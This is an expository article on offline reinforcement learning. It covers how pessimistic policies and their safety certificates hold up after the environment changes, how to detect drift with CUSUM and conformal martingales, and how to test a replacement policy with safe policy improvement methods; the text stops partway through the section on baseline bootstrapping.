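# Adapting Pessimistic Policies Safely After Deployment

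## What is a pessimistic policy, and what does its safety guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions, usually by trial and error. In medicine, driving and much of robotics, mistakes would do too much damage, so developers train the agent on records of past decisions instead. These records always have gaps. To account for them, developers choose a pessimistic policy for its worst plausible value given the limited data, rather than its estimated value. Such a policy often comes with a safety guarantee, but the guarantee applies to the environment that produced the records, and the policy may have to work in a different one.

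### Decisions, returns and values

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the actions the directions it can take. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

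A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may fix one action per state, or it may take account of everything that has happened so far. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards weighted down:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. γ can be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. The value function gives a policy's expected return from each starting state, and training searches for a policy with a high value. The search is hard because an action with a good reward now can lead to a state where only poor rewards follow.

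In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a dataset it cannot add to. The behaviour policy is whatever collected the data, such as doctors, human drivers or an older program. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a hospital that must learn from its existing files because it cannot run new experiments on past patients.

### Why an offline agent should distrust rarely tried actions

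Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show the problem in the simplest case, a single decision among several actions with noisy rewards. The natural estimate of an action's value is its average reward in the dataset. This average is correct in expectation, but its error depends on how many times the action was tried. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 tries is typically off by 0.1, and a single try by 1. If all the actions are equally good and the agent picks the one with the highest average, it tends to pick an action that was tried once and happened to get a high reward. Because the agent chooses using the same data that contain the errors, it tends to select overestimated actions. Longer tasks make this worse, because accurate estimates would require a dataset that contains many tries of every action in every state.

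An agent that can still gather data recovers from the mistake. It tries the overrated action, gets a disappointing reward and lowers its estimate. Many online algorithms even add a bonus to uncertain actions to encourage such trials. An offline agent gets no correction before deployment, so Jin and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task, and for each state s and action a it computes

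pessimistic value(s, a) = estimated reward(s, a) + estimated next value(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

where Γ is the uncertainty penalty. In each state it selects the action with the highest pessimistic value, carries that value back to the preceding step, and repeats.

Jin and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the data, the penalty Γ is at least as large as the estimation error for all states, actions and steps at once. When this holds, the value that the algorithm computes for its chosen policy is a lower bound on that policy's true value. The same condition also bounds how far the policy falls short of the best one. One simple penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times a state and action occur together in the data, so four times as many occurrences halve it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning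 with Structures* (2025) criticises this penalty as overly pessimistic because it ignores how much outcomes vary, and favours one based on their estimated variance. Conservative Q-learning, a popular method for neural networks, uses no counts and instead lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data.

Suppose, for example, that a robot carries parcels across a site by one of two routes, and the value of a route is the probability that a parcel arrives on time. The robot learns from the records of human drivers, who nearly always took the slow route around the edge. It estimates 0.80 for the slow route, with a penalty of 0.05, and 0.90 for the fast route, with a penalty of 0.30. Subtracting the penalties gives floors of 0.75 and 0.60, so the pessimistic policy takes the slow route, although an agent that used only the estimates would take the fast one. Under the square-root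 rule, the fast route's penalty is six times as large because the records hold 36 times as many trips by the slow route. The fast route may well be better, but the robot has too little evidence to rely on it.

### Worst cases and cost limits

Robust MDPs reach a similar caution without an explicit penalty. The designer draws up an uncertainty set, the collection of environments that the training procedure treats as possible. It might hold all transition probabilities within some distance of the observed frequencies, with a larger distance where the data are thin. Training then solves

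maximise over policies π: the minimum, over environments P in the uncertainty set, of R(π, P)

where R is the expected return. Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the worst environment in the set. The result is a floor for every environment inside the set. It implies nothing about an environment outside.

In the basic model, the adversary picks the environment once, before the first action, so a policy can use what it observes to adapt. One of Grand-Clément's examples has a starting state with two actions. One action leads to a good state worth 1, the other to a bad state worth 0, and both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set holds two environments, which differ only in which action is the good one. In the worst case, a policy that ignores history can do no better than choose at random every round. A policy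 that chooses at random once, then repeats the action if it led to the good state and switches if it didn't, will reach the good state on every later round. At γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.4 for the policy that always chooses at random and about 4.3 for the policy that learns, out of a possible 4.7. Learning after deployment can therefore raise the guaranteed worst-case return, as long as both environments were in the set from the start and the true one doesn't change. If the environment could change between rounds, the first observation would not show which action is good in the next round.

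A constrained MDP measures harm as a cost, separate from reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the offline problem as finding, from a fixed dataset, the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a threshold κ. For the robot, each collision might cost 1, and κ might be 0.01 per trip. Faster deliveries then cannot make up for collisions beyond that limit, as they could if the designer subtracted collisions from the reward. But the limit applies only to the average, which *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out is weaker than safety at every step and different from a high probability that a whole run stays safe. A robot that has ten collisions on one trip in a thousand, and none on the rest, meets the limit exactly. Thin data also make the cost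 estimate less reliable, so a pessimistic method has to add its penalty to that estimate instead of subtracting it, as it does for reward.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a statement that a given policy meets a given standard, with a stated probability, in a stated set of environments. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, spell out all of the parts. Their example is a drone that flies to a target past obstacles in changeable weather. In light wind it could safely take the short way, but a robust policy may take a detour through emptier space, so as to cope with strong wind too. Their method samples a number of environments (in effect, days of weather), trains a policy on some of them and checks it on the others. The resulting certificate has the form

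Pr{ r(π, J̃) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − η

Here π is the policy and J̃ the promised level of performance. The risk r is the probability that performance will fall below J̃ in a new environment drawn from the same unknown distribution. ε allows for an unlucky day, and η for an unlucky sample of days during testing. With J̃ = 0.75, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the developer would have 99% confidence that the drone's chance of success falls below 0.75 on at most 5% of days. A higher J̃ carries a higher risk, and Schnitzer and colleagues let the developer make that trade-off explicitly by leaving out the worst few sampled environments.

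The quantity a safety guarantee bounds matters as much as the probability that the guarantee holds. Pessimistic value iteration gives a lower bound on a policy's own value. The guarantees in Steier's survey mostly bound the gap between a policy and the best policy, so a policy can meet them and still do badly if even the best policy does badly. A cost limit restricts only harm, so a robot can satisfy it by never leaving its charging bay.

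Most certificates leave implicit the range of environments they cover. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) is a partial exception. One of its policies has a guaranteed expected success rate of 77.6%, with probability 0.99 over the sampled training environments. Another version of the method gives a bound that also holds for other distributions of environments, if their divergence from the original is at most 0.0819. Anyone who could measure the divergence after deployment would know whether the certificate still applied. Jin and colleagues assume that the data come from the same MDP in which the policy will act. They call this assumption minimal, which is accurate for a theorem about learning from records, but it may not hold after deployment. Even in the original environment, the penalty does not cover every error. Steier notes that it accounts for scarce data, but that a model of the wrong form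 can make errors with high confidence where data are plentiful.

### Drift, breaks and self-inflicted change

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an unfamiliar situation from a changed environment. If the robot turns into a corner of the site that the records barely cover, the site is still the same and the penalty already allowed for the gap in the data, so the certificate holds. If the ground in that corner has since turned to mud, the transition probabilities have changed and the certificate no longer applies. The two cases can look the same to the robot, and the paper leaves diagnosing an unknown change as an open problem. It also finds that no single method copes best with every kind of change, whether in starting states, sensors, transitions or rewards, so a good result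 under one kind is weak evidence about the others.

Change can be gradual (drift), as when paving wears down over a year, or sudden (a break), as when a contractor closes a gate overnight. Under drift, a floor may stay true for some time while the margin above it shrinks, but a break can make it false immediately. The right response also depends on the type of change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) observes that an agent that keeps its entire history may do well while rewards shift slowly, but badly after an abrupt change in what its actions do, because most of what it remembers is then wrong.

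The policy itself can also cause the change. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes the matching system of the ride-hailing company Lyft, where each assignment moves a driver and so alters the supply of drivers for later passengers. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies such "performative" environments in general, with recommendation and traffic routing as examples. Where other agents respond to the policy, a small adjustment to it can cause a large shift in the environment. This makes a certificate harder to rely on, because the records describe the environment under the behaviour policy, and deploying any other policy may alter it. If a whole fleet of robots adopts the slow route because it was reliable, the fleet may clog it. Such change can be gradual or sudden. Outside causes may also be at work at the same time, which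 is why *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a "hybrid" category alongside the passive and active ones.

### When the floor gives way

Suppose building work now narrows the slow route. Its true value drops to 0.55, while the fast route's is 0.85. The certified floor of 0.75 is now false, although nobody made a mistake in computing it. The robot's dataset, estimates and penalties haven't changed, so it keeps taking the slow route and gives up 0.30 of a delivery on every trip.

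The robot can detect that the slow route has become worse by counting late parcels. Over 20 trips it should expect 11 parcels on time, whereas the old floor implied an average of at least 15. But a route with a true value of 0.75 would also deliver 11 or fewer on time in about 4% of such trials, so 20 trips give strong evidence but not proof, and about nine parcels arrive late in the process. The count also gives no information about the fast route, whose floor of 0.60 comes from the same outdated records and is no more reliable. To learn about the fast route the robot has to take it, which its training discourages. In this case the trial would help, but if the building work had blocked the fast route instead, the same trial would have lost parcels.

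Developers mostly freeze the policy at deployment. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did not learn during its matches, and the rules of Go were not going to change. The safety argument for freezing is that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and list its failures in advance. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. They point to Lyft, whose continually learning system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue, and to the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, which updates every two hours or so and reached a 28% higher acceptance rate while showing 21% fewer suggestions. These are real gains in average performance, made in businesses with plentiful feedback where a single error does little harm. Neither result is a worst-case guarantee, and Lyft ran extensive live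 experiments before it used its system everywhere.

A parcel robot has less room for error, and a hospital has even less. If the robot's operators leave its policy unchanged, they still understand how it behaves, but its guaranteed minimum performance no longer holds. If the robot adapts, it could improve from 0.55 to 0.85, but only by making trips that the original guarantee does not cover.

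## How far does the guarantee carry into a changed environment?

A certificate doesn't cover a new environment, but if the environment has changed only slightly, a fixed policy's return can't change by much, and a short calculation bounds the difference. That calculation requires a measure of how much the environment has changed, which operators rarely have. They also need a way to tell from the policy's results that the certificate no longer holds.

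### A bound on the change in return

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) prove a bound of this kind in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. Their reward change, ε_R, is the largest change in the expected reward of any action in any state. To get their transition change, ε_P, they add up the absolute changes in next-state probabilities for each action in each state, then take the largest sum. The sum counts any shift in probability twice, once for the next state that loses it and once for the one that gains it, so an ε_P of 0.001 means that an action leads somewhere different at most once in 2,000 tries.

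Suppose first that only the rewards change. Each step then pays at most ε_R more or less than before, and the discounted total changes by at most

ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R / (1 − γ)

Now suppose that only the transitions change. The policy starts in the same state in both environments. After one step, the probabilities of being in each state differ by at most ε_P in total. After two steps they differ by at most 2ε_P, because the second step adds its own difference to the first, and after t steps by at most tε_P. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, the expected reward at step t changes by at most tε_P × R_max. Discounting these amounts and adding them up gives

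R_max ε_P(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

The sum of the two results is the constant in Chandak and colleagues' Theorem 1:

change in return ≤ γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, a transition change of ε_P = 0.001 could shift the return by up to 9.9, out of a maximum of 100. A reward change of 0.001 could shift it by only 0.1. Transitions matter more because a robot that goes astray on step 10 may stay astray for the rest of the episode, whereas a lower reward on step 10 affects only that step. For the same reason, the bound is very sensitive to γ, which sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, the same transition change could shift the return by up to 0.09 out of 10, or 0.9% instead of 9.9%.

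The bound applies to each change from one episode to the next. If the environment drifts by 0.001 every episode, the permitted shift grows by 9.9 per episode and reaches 99 after ten. Chandak and colleagues themselves consider the bound too large to be useful unless the environment barely changes. Their algorithm, SPIN, instead assumes that the policy's performance follows a smooth trend.

They also give an example in which the bound holds exactly, but its discount factor is 0, so the transition term vanishes and the example doesn't test it. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) finds the exact worst case for rewards between 0 and 1. Its example amounts to a robot that earns 1 on every step and never breaks down. In the new environment, the robot has a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking down for good on each step, after which it earns nothing. This lowers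 the effective discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.9895 (0.99 × 0.9995), and the return falls from 100 to 95.3. No transition change of 0.001 can lower any policy's return by more than this 4.7.

Most of the gap between 4.7 and 9.9 comes from the range of the rewards. If they ran from −1 to 1, the exact worst case would be 9.4, so the older bound is nearly right for small changes. It is far too high for large ones. At a transition change of 0.1, the standard formula for rewards between 0 and 1 allows a loss of 495 from a return that can't exceed 100, whereas the exact loss is at most 83. The standard formula lets the differences between the two environments accumulate without limit, although probabilities can't differ by more than their total. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that sharper analysis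 can improve the bound little further, and that improvements must come from how developers train their models of the environment.

Both bounds assume that the change happens wherever it does the most damage, so they can count a closed gate on the fast route even when the robot always takes the slow one. Chandak and colleagues' proof weights the change in each state by how often the policy visits it, until a late step replaces all of these changes with the largest.

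If a developer has certified a floor of 75 and knows that the transition change is at most 0.001, the floor in the new environment is at least 70.3. But few operators will know such a limit on the change. Measuring a chance of 1 in 2,000 takes many thousands of tries, and the bound requires such a measurement for every action in every state.

### The price of a larger uncertainty set

The developer could instead train against an uncertainty set large enough to include the change. The guarantee then covers the new environment from the start, but the guaranteed return is lower. In Lobel and Parr's example, it is 95.3 if the set allows a transition change of 0.001, and 66.9 if the set allows 0.01. A gate that closes overnight can take an action's chance of success from 1 to 0, which is a transition change of 2, the largest possible. If the set allowed this in every state, the guaranteed return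 would be 1 out of 100.

A lower floor reduces the robot's performance only when the larger set leads training to a different policy. Suppose the robot could do another job with a reward of 0.8 per step, in conditions so well known that the designer allows for no change in them. That job is worth 80. With the smaller set, training selects the job with a reward of 1 per step, because its floor of 95.3 is higher. With the larger set, that floor is 66.9, so training selects the 0.8 job. The choice flips at an allowed change of about 0.005. The extra caution lowers the return by 20 out of 100 in every episode if the environment never changes, and raises it by 13 if the worst change in the larger set occurs.

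The drone in Schnitzer and colleagues' work also takes a longer route as a precaution against strong wind. Whether such a precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely the change is, which a worst-case method ignores. A designer can reduce the lost performance by guarding against only particular changes, such as gate closures, but must then foresee which ones will happen.

### A test on unseen patients

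Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when training allows for almost no variation. They used a diabetes simulator in which a policy recommends insulin doses and meals, and the patient may not comply. The policy can't observe the traits that make patients differ, such as insulin sensitivity. The experiment covered 72 combinations of eight safe learning algorithms, three types of diabetes (type 1 with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. For each combination, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on a single patient in one-day episodes, then ran it for seven simulated days on new patients.

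These algorithms limit expected harm during training, but they learn by trial and error in the simulator and are not pessimistic about limited data. The experiment therefore tests whether a safety constraint carries over, but does not show how much being pessimistic would have helped.

The main measure was the share of time that a patient's blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A second measure, the risk index, penalises dangerous lows and highs. On the patients used in training, seven of the eight algorithms averaged between 83% and 89% of time in range, with a risk index below 5. On unseen patients, the same seven averaged between 74% and 78%, with a risk index between 5.7 and 6.6. All seven had met the standard that Kwon and colleagues give as an example (more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5) on the training patients, but none met it on the unseen ones. The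 unseen patients spent two or three more hours a day outside the healthy range. The eighth algorithm already performed poorly on its training patients, with 37% of time in range.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a separate component that forecasts a patient's glucose and steers the policy away from doses likely to cause harm. It helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 14 points for each of the two best algorithms, to 93% and 95%. In type 1 diabetes, six algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points and the other two lost less than a point. For type 2 patients without a pump, gains ranged from under 1 point to 12, and three algorithms made glucose more variable. Across the 24 combinations of algorithm and patient group, 2 met the example standard without the shield and 14 met it with the shield.

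The policies stayed frozen, so all of the improvement came from the shield. But the shield's guarantee depends on accurate forecasts. It blocks doses forecast to take glucose below 80 rather than 70, so a forecast can be up to 10 too high without glucose falling below 70. The forecaster adapts to each patient's recent history, so it can account for differences that appear there. Kwon and colleagues, who tested only simulated patients, warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

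### Counting failures

An operator who can't measure the change in the environment can still count how often the policy fails. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe in a survey of the field. It keeps a score that starts at 0 and changes after every episode:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(probability of the outcome after the change / probability before it))

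The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. It resets negative scores to 0 because a long run of good results would otherwise push the score far below 0 and delay the alarm once failures begin.

Suppose a policy has been failing in 1% of episodes and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2%. A failure is twice as likely at the new rate, so each one adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score. Each success subtracts 0.0102, so one failure cancels about 68 successes. With an average of one failure per 100 episodes, the score keeps sinking back towards 0, but with one per 50 it climbs by an average of 0.0039 per episode. With a threshold of ln 1000, which is 6.9, the alarm then takes roughly 1,800 episodes to go off. About 35 of them fail, compared with 18 at the old rate.

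The threshold of ln 1000 ensures that false alarms are at least 1,000 episodes apart on average. In this example the actual average gap is much longer, so an operator who can tolerate more false alarms could lower the threshold and find the change sooner. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with noisy measurements whose average shifts slightly after the 500th. A threshold of 2 detects the shift after 60 more measurements. A threshold of 1 would be quicker, but it gives a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

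A better test would not help much. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any test with the same average gap between false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) restates the underlying limit. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is at least the logarithm of that gap divided by the average evidence per observation, which is 0.0039 in the example. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. The delay can become very long when the environment changes only slightly, because each observation then provides little evidence of the change.

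Large changes can be detected quickly. If the failure rate jumps from 1% to 10%, a test tuned to that jump needs about 48 episodes and 5 failures. For the parcel robot whose share of late deliveries rose from 20% to 45%, a test tuned to that rise would need about 43 trips, 20 of them late. Gradual drift is harder to detect, partly because CUSUM has to be tuned in advance to a particular change. The score of the test tuned to 2% rises on average only if the true failure rate is above 1.44%. If the rate creeps up from 1% to 1.4%, failures become 40% more common, but the test would raise an alarm only by chance.

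### Betting against the original environment

Conformal test martingales avoid the need to specify the new environment. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain them as a betting game. The operator first collects reference scores from the original environment, such as the times of past trips. For each new trip, the test computes p, the fraction of reference times that were shorter. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each trip, chooses a stake η. The trip then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

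1 + η(p − 0.5)

In the original environment this is a fair game, which is what "martingale" means, and the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the test runs. If trips slow down so that each new one takes longer than 80% of the reference trips, a gambler who stakes 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 each time and passes 20 on the twelfth trip.

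The usual version of the test adds each new score to the reference set. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) show that this slows detection, because after a change the reference set fills up with slow trips and further slow trips begin to look normal. They keep the set fixed instead, but a fixed set is only a sample, and its quirks could let the gambler profit when nothing has changed. So they tax every bet by enough to cover the likely sampling error. At 95% confidence and with their simplest formula, the taxed test misses any change that moves the average of p by less than about 0.04 with 1,000 reference scores, or 0.14 with 100. A small dataset therefore makes a policy harder to monitor as well as harder to train. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also uses a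 fixed set, but replaces the tax with an exact formula for where the next score should rank, given the earlier ones.

Most deployed policies work normally for a long time before anything changes, and the fixed-reference test is slower to detect a change after such a period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that its median delay was 24 rounds when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal rounds. The gambler loses money during the normal period and has to win it back. Their remedy divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting in each round, so the gambler who starts just after the change has no losses to recover. In a test where photographs became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the new method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the older one.

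Liu and colleagues prove that if the chance of ever having a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, the detection delay has to grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. CUSUM's delay doesn't grow this way, but CUSUM is certain to give a false alarm if it runs long enough. For a fleet whose operators can check alarms easily, CUSUM's guarantee may be more useful. If every alarm takes a hospital's system out of service, a limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm is worth some extra delay.

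These fixed-reference tests assume that scores from the original environment are independent. A robot's position at one step depends on its position at the step before, so the operator should use one score per trip, which means waiting for trips to finish. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the certificate itself within a single episode. A barrier certificate gives each state a danger score, which is at least 1 in every unsafe state and should never rise on average from one step to the next. If the score starts at 0.05, the system has at least a 95% chance of staying safe. The monitor bets that the score will rise, and a wealth of 20 is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the environment. The limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately, so at the 5% level a valid certificate could still trigger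 as many as 50 alarms in 1,000 episodes. The wealth also resets with each episode, which makes a slight violation spread over many episodes hard to detect.

An alarm from this monitor is evidence against the certificate, but it doesn't predict an accident. Tests that use only a system's inputs are similarly limited, because many input changes are harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If its patients become somewhat younger, the predictions may stay reliable, since young people are well represented in the data and easier to predict. But if a new strain of microbe is especially severe in children, the predictions become wrong even though the patients look the same. WATCH therefore runs one test on the inputs alone and another on inputs and outcomes together. When the only change is a mild shift in the inputs,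 it gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones and continues without an alarm. If only the second test raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. This diagnosis requires outcomes, and Liu and colleagues point out that these usually arrive late or not at all.

### What reweighting can repair

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such repairs restore a certificate. The paper studied a gate that passes on a model's answer only when the answer seems reliable. This is a simpler problem than reinforcement learning because one answer doesn't affect the next question. The model sorted requests to a virtual assistant by topic, and the certificate required at least 90% of the answers the gate passed on to be correct.

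In one experiment, Priye and colleagues raised the share of requests outside the assistant's range to 30%, from about 6% in the original data. The old gate's accuracy fell to 75%. Reweighting the old data with the exact proportions of the new mix brought accuracy back to 94%, but the gate then answered only 46% of requests. When they had to estimate those proportions, the gate answered 69% of requests, but its accuracy was 87%, below the certified standard.

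Another experiment turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors but left the requests unchanged. Reweighting can't correct for this change, because the new requests look exactly like the old ones, so they don't show which past cases to trust. When the change affected 5% of these answers, recalibrating with fresh labels restored accuracy to 91%, and the gate answered about half of the requests. At 10%, recalibration made the gate refuse every request. The monitor offered little protection before recalibration. For a change of 2.5%, it had raised an alarm in only 11.3% of cases after 2,000 probes.

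The parcel robot could face either problem. If more of its parcels now start from the far side of the site, its operators can give more weight to old trips that began there. If the ground has turned to mud, they need new trips, because the old ones were made on dry ground and reweighting them can't show what happens in mud.

A policy that still meets its standard after the environment changes can require many more examples to certify again. Priye and colleagues calculate how many examples a developer needs for an 80% chance of getting a certificate that allows an error rate of 10% and must hold for fifty groups of cases at once. If the true error rate is 5%, each group needs 450 examples. If a change in the environment has raised it to 9%, the policy is still within the limit, but each group needs 13,407 examples.

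## How can a new policy be tested before it replaces the old one?

An operator who suspects that a policy is out of date can train a replacement, but deploying it untested risks worse performance. Safe policy improvement means replacing the existing, trusted policy, called the baseline, only when the new one is, with high probability, at least as good. Because the new policy has no record of its own, the operator has to estimate its performance from the baseline's records. This is easiest when the environment stays the same.

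### Judging one policy by another's records

The standard tool is importance sampling, which gives each recorded episode a weight according to how much more likely it would have been under the new policy. Suppose the parcel robot's baseline picks the slow route on 90% of trips and the fast route on 10%, at random, and a candidate policy would pick each half the time. A fast trip is five times as likely under the candidate (0.5 / 0.1), so every fast trip in the records counts five times. A slow trip counts 5/9 times (0.5 / 0.9). If 72 of 90 slow trips and 9 of 10 fast trips were on time, the candidate's estimated success rate is

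(72 × 5/9 + 9 × 5) / 100 = 0.85

This estimate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on ten fast trips. If one more of them had been late, the estimate would have been 0.80.

When an episode contains several decisions, their weights multiply. If the robot faced this choice ten times per episode, an episode with ten fast choices would have a weight of nearly 10 million, and one with ten slow choices would have a weight of about 0.003. Almost every recorded episode would have little effect on the estimate, and a rare one could dominate it.

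The method also needs the baseline to have tried whatever the candidate would do. If the robot always takes the slow route, reweighting its past runs can't show how the fast one performs. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, the estimate is then too low, which is safer than too high. But an operator who wants to test replacements later has to let the baseline make some choices at random and log the probabilities of those choices.

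### Choosing on one part of the data, testing on the other

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns such estimates into a test. The user sets a minimum performance, usually the baseline's estimated performance, and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the baseline stays in place. The probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

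The algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. Without this split, the true error rate could exceed the intended one. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and the search compares far more than two. Because the algorithm chooses a single candidate before looking at the test data, only one policy can pass by luck. During the search, it favours policies that it predicts will pass. When data are scarce, it also mixes the candidate with the baseline, because a high estimate for a policy far from the baseline is more likely to be due to noise.

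The strictest version of the test uses a lower bound that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) had introduced in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. It caps each weighted return at a value c, so that one huge weight can't dominate, and then computes

lower bound = average − s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where n is the number of test episodes and s the standard deviation of the capped returns. Suppose the robot has 1,000 test trips in the same proportions as before. With δ = 0.05 and c = 5, the bound is 0.85 − 0.114 − 0.043, or 0.693. The baseline's success rate is 0.81, so the candidate fails, although it really is better. It would need about 10,100 test trips to pass.

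This bound makes no assumption about how the returns vary. A t-test, which treats their average as normally distributed, would pass the same candidate after about 3,000 trips. The third version, a bootstrap, resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. On a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the method found improvements from 900 episodes with the strict bound, and an incremental version with the bootstrap needed as few as 50. The two looser tests can in principle exceed the permitted error rate. With 5% permitted, Thomas and colleagues found error rates below 0.6% on the hill problem and no errors on a small grid or on advertising data from a large company.

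The error rate δ applies to a single update. The 2015 paper bounded the chance of at least one bad update in k rounds at 2δ, which Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. An operator who wants a total error rate of 5% over 20 updates could allow only 0.25% for each, which requires more data per update. The experiments also reused old test episodes in later rounds, which weakens the guarantee because those episodes had already influenced which policy ran next and therefore which candidates were tested.

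### Comparing both policies in the same environment

A fixed minimum works badly when the baseline's own value is uncertain. A cautious operator might then require the candidate's worst plausible value to exceed the baseline's best plausible value. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show that this rule can reject a policy that is certain to be better. In their example, both policies end up in the same state, which could be worth either +10 or −10. The candidate earns 1 more on the way there, so it beats the baseline by 1 in either case. But it fails the test because its worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10.

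Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within each possible environment and look for

maximise over policies π: the minimum, over environments P in the uncertainty set, of R(π, P) − R(baseline, P)

The baseline scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the true environment is in the set, the chosen policy can't be worse than the baseline. But it may have to choose its actions at random. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in one possible environment and nothing in another, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

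Finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that treats the results of the baseline's actions as known exactly, because the baseline usually generated the data and its actions are the best documented. The shortcut turns the problem into an ordinary robust MDP, which a computer can solve quickly. But the guarantee now holds only if the baseline's results really are known, and even a long-serving baseline rarely visits some states. In a test on buying and selling stored energy, where the battery's physics were known but prices were not, the shortcut gave the best results in most cases.

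*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also bounds the improvement over the baseline directly, rather than bounding each policy's value separately. Its method abstains where the best choice is uncertain and uses the baseline's choice there. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

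Laroche and colleagues introduced baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, in 2019. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) describes its rule. If a state and action occur together fewer than N times in the data, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. Otherwise it can choose freely. Suppose the baseline turns left at a junction 60% of the time, goes straight 30% and turns right 10%, and the data contain fewer than N right turns there. The new policy must still turn right 10% of the time, but it can put the other 90% on whichever of the remaining actions looks better.

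The new policy's value is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)) − estimated improvement

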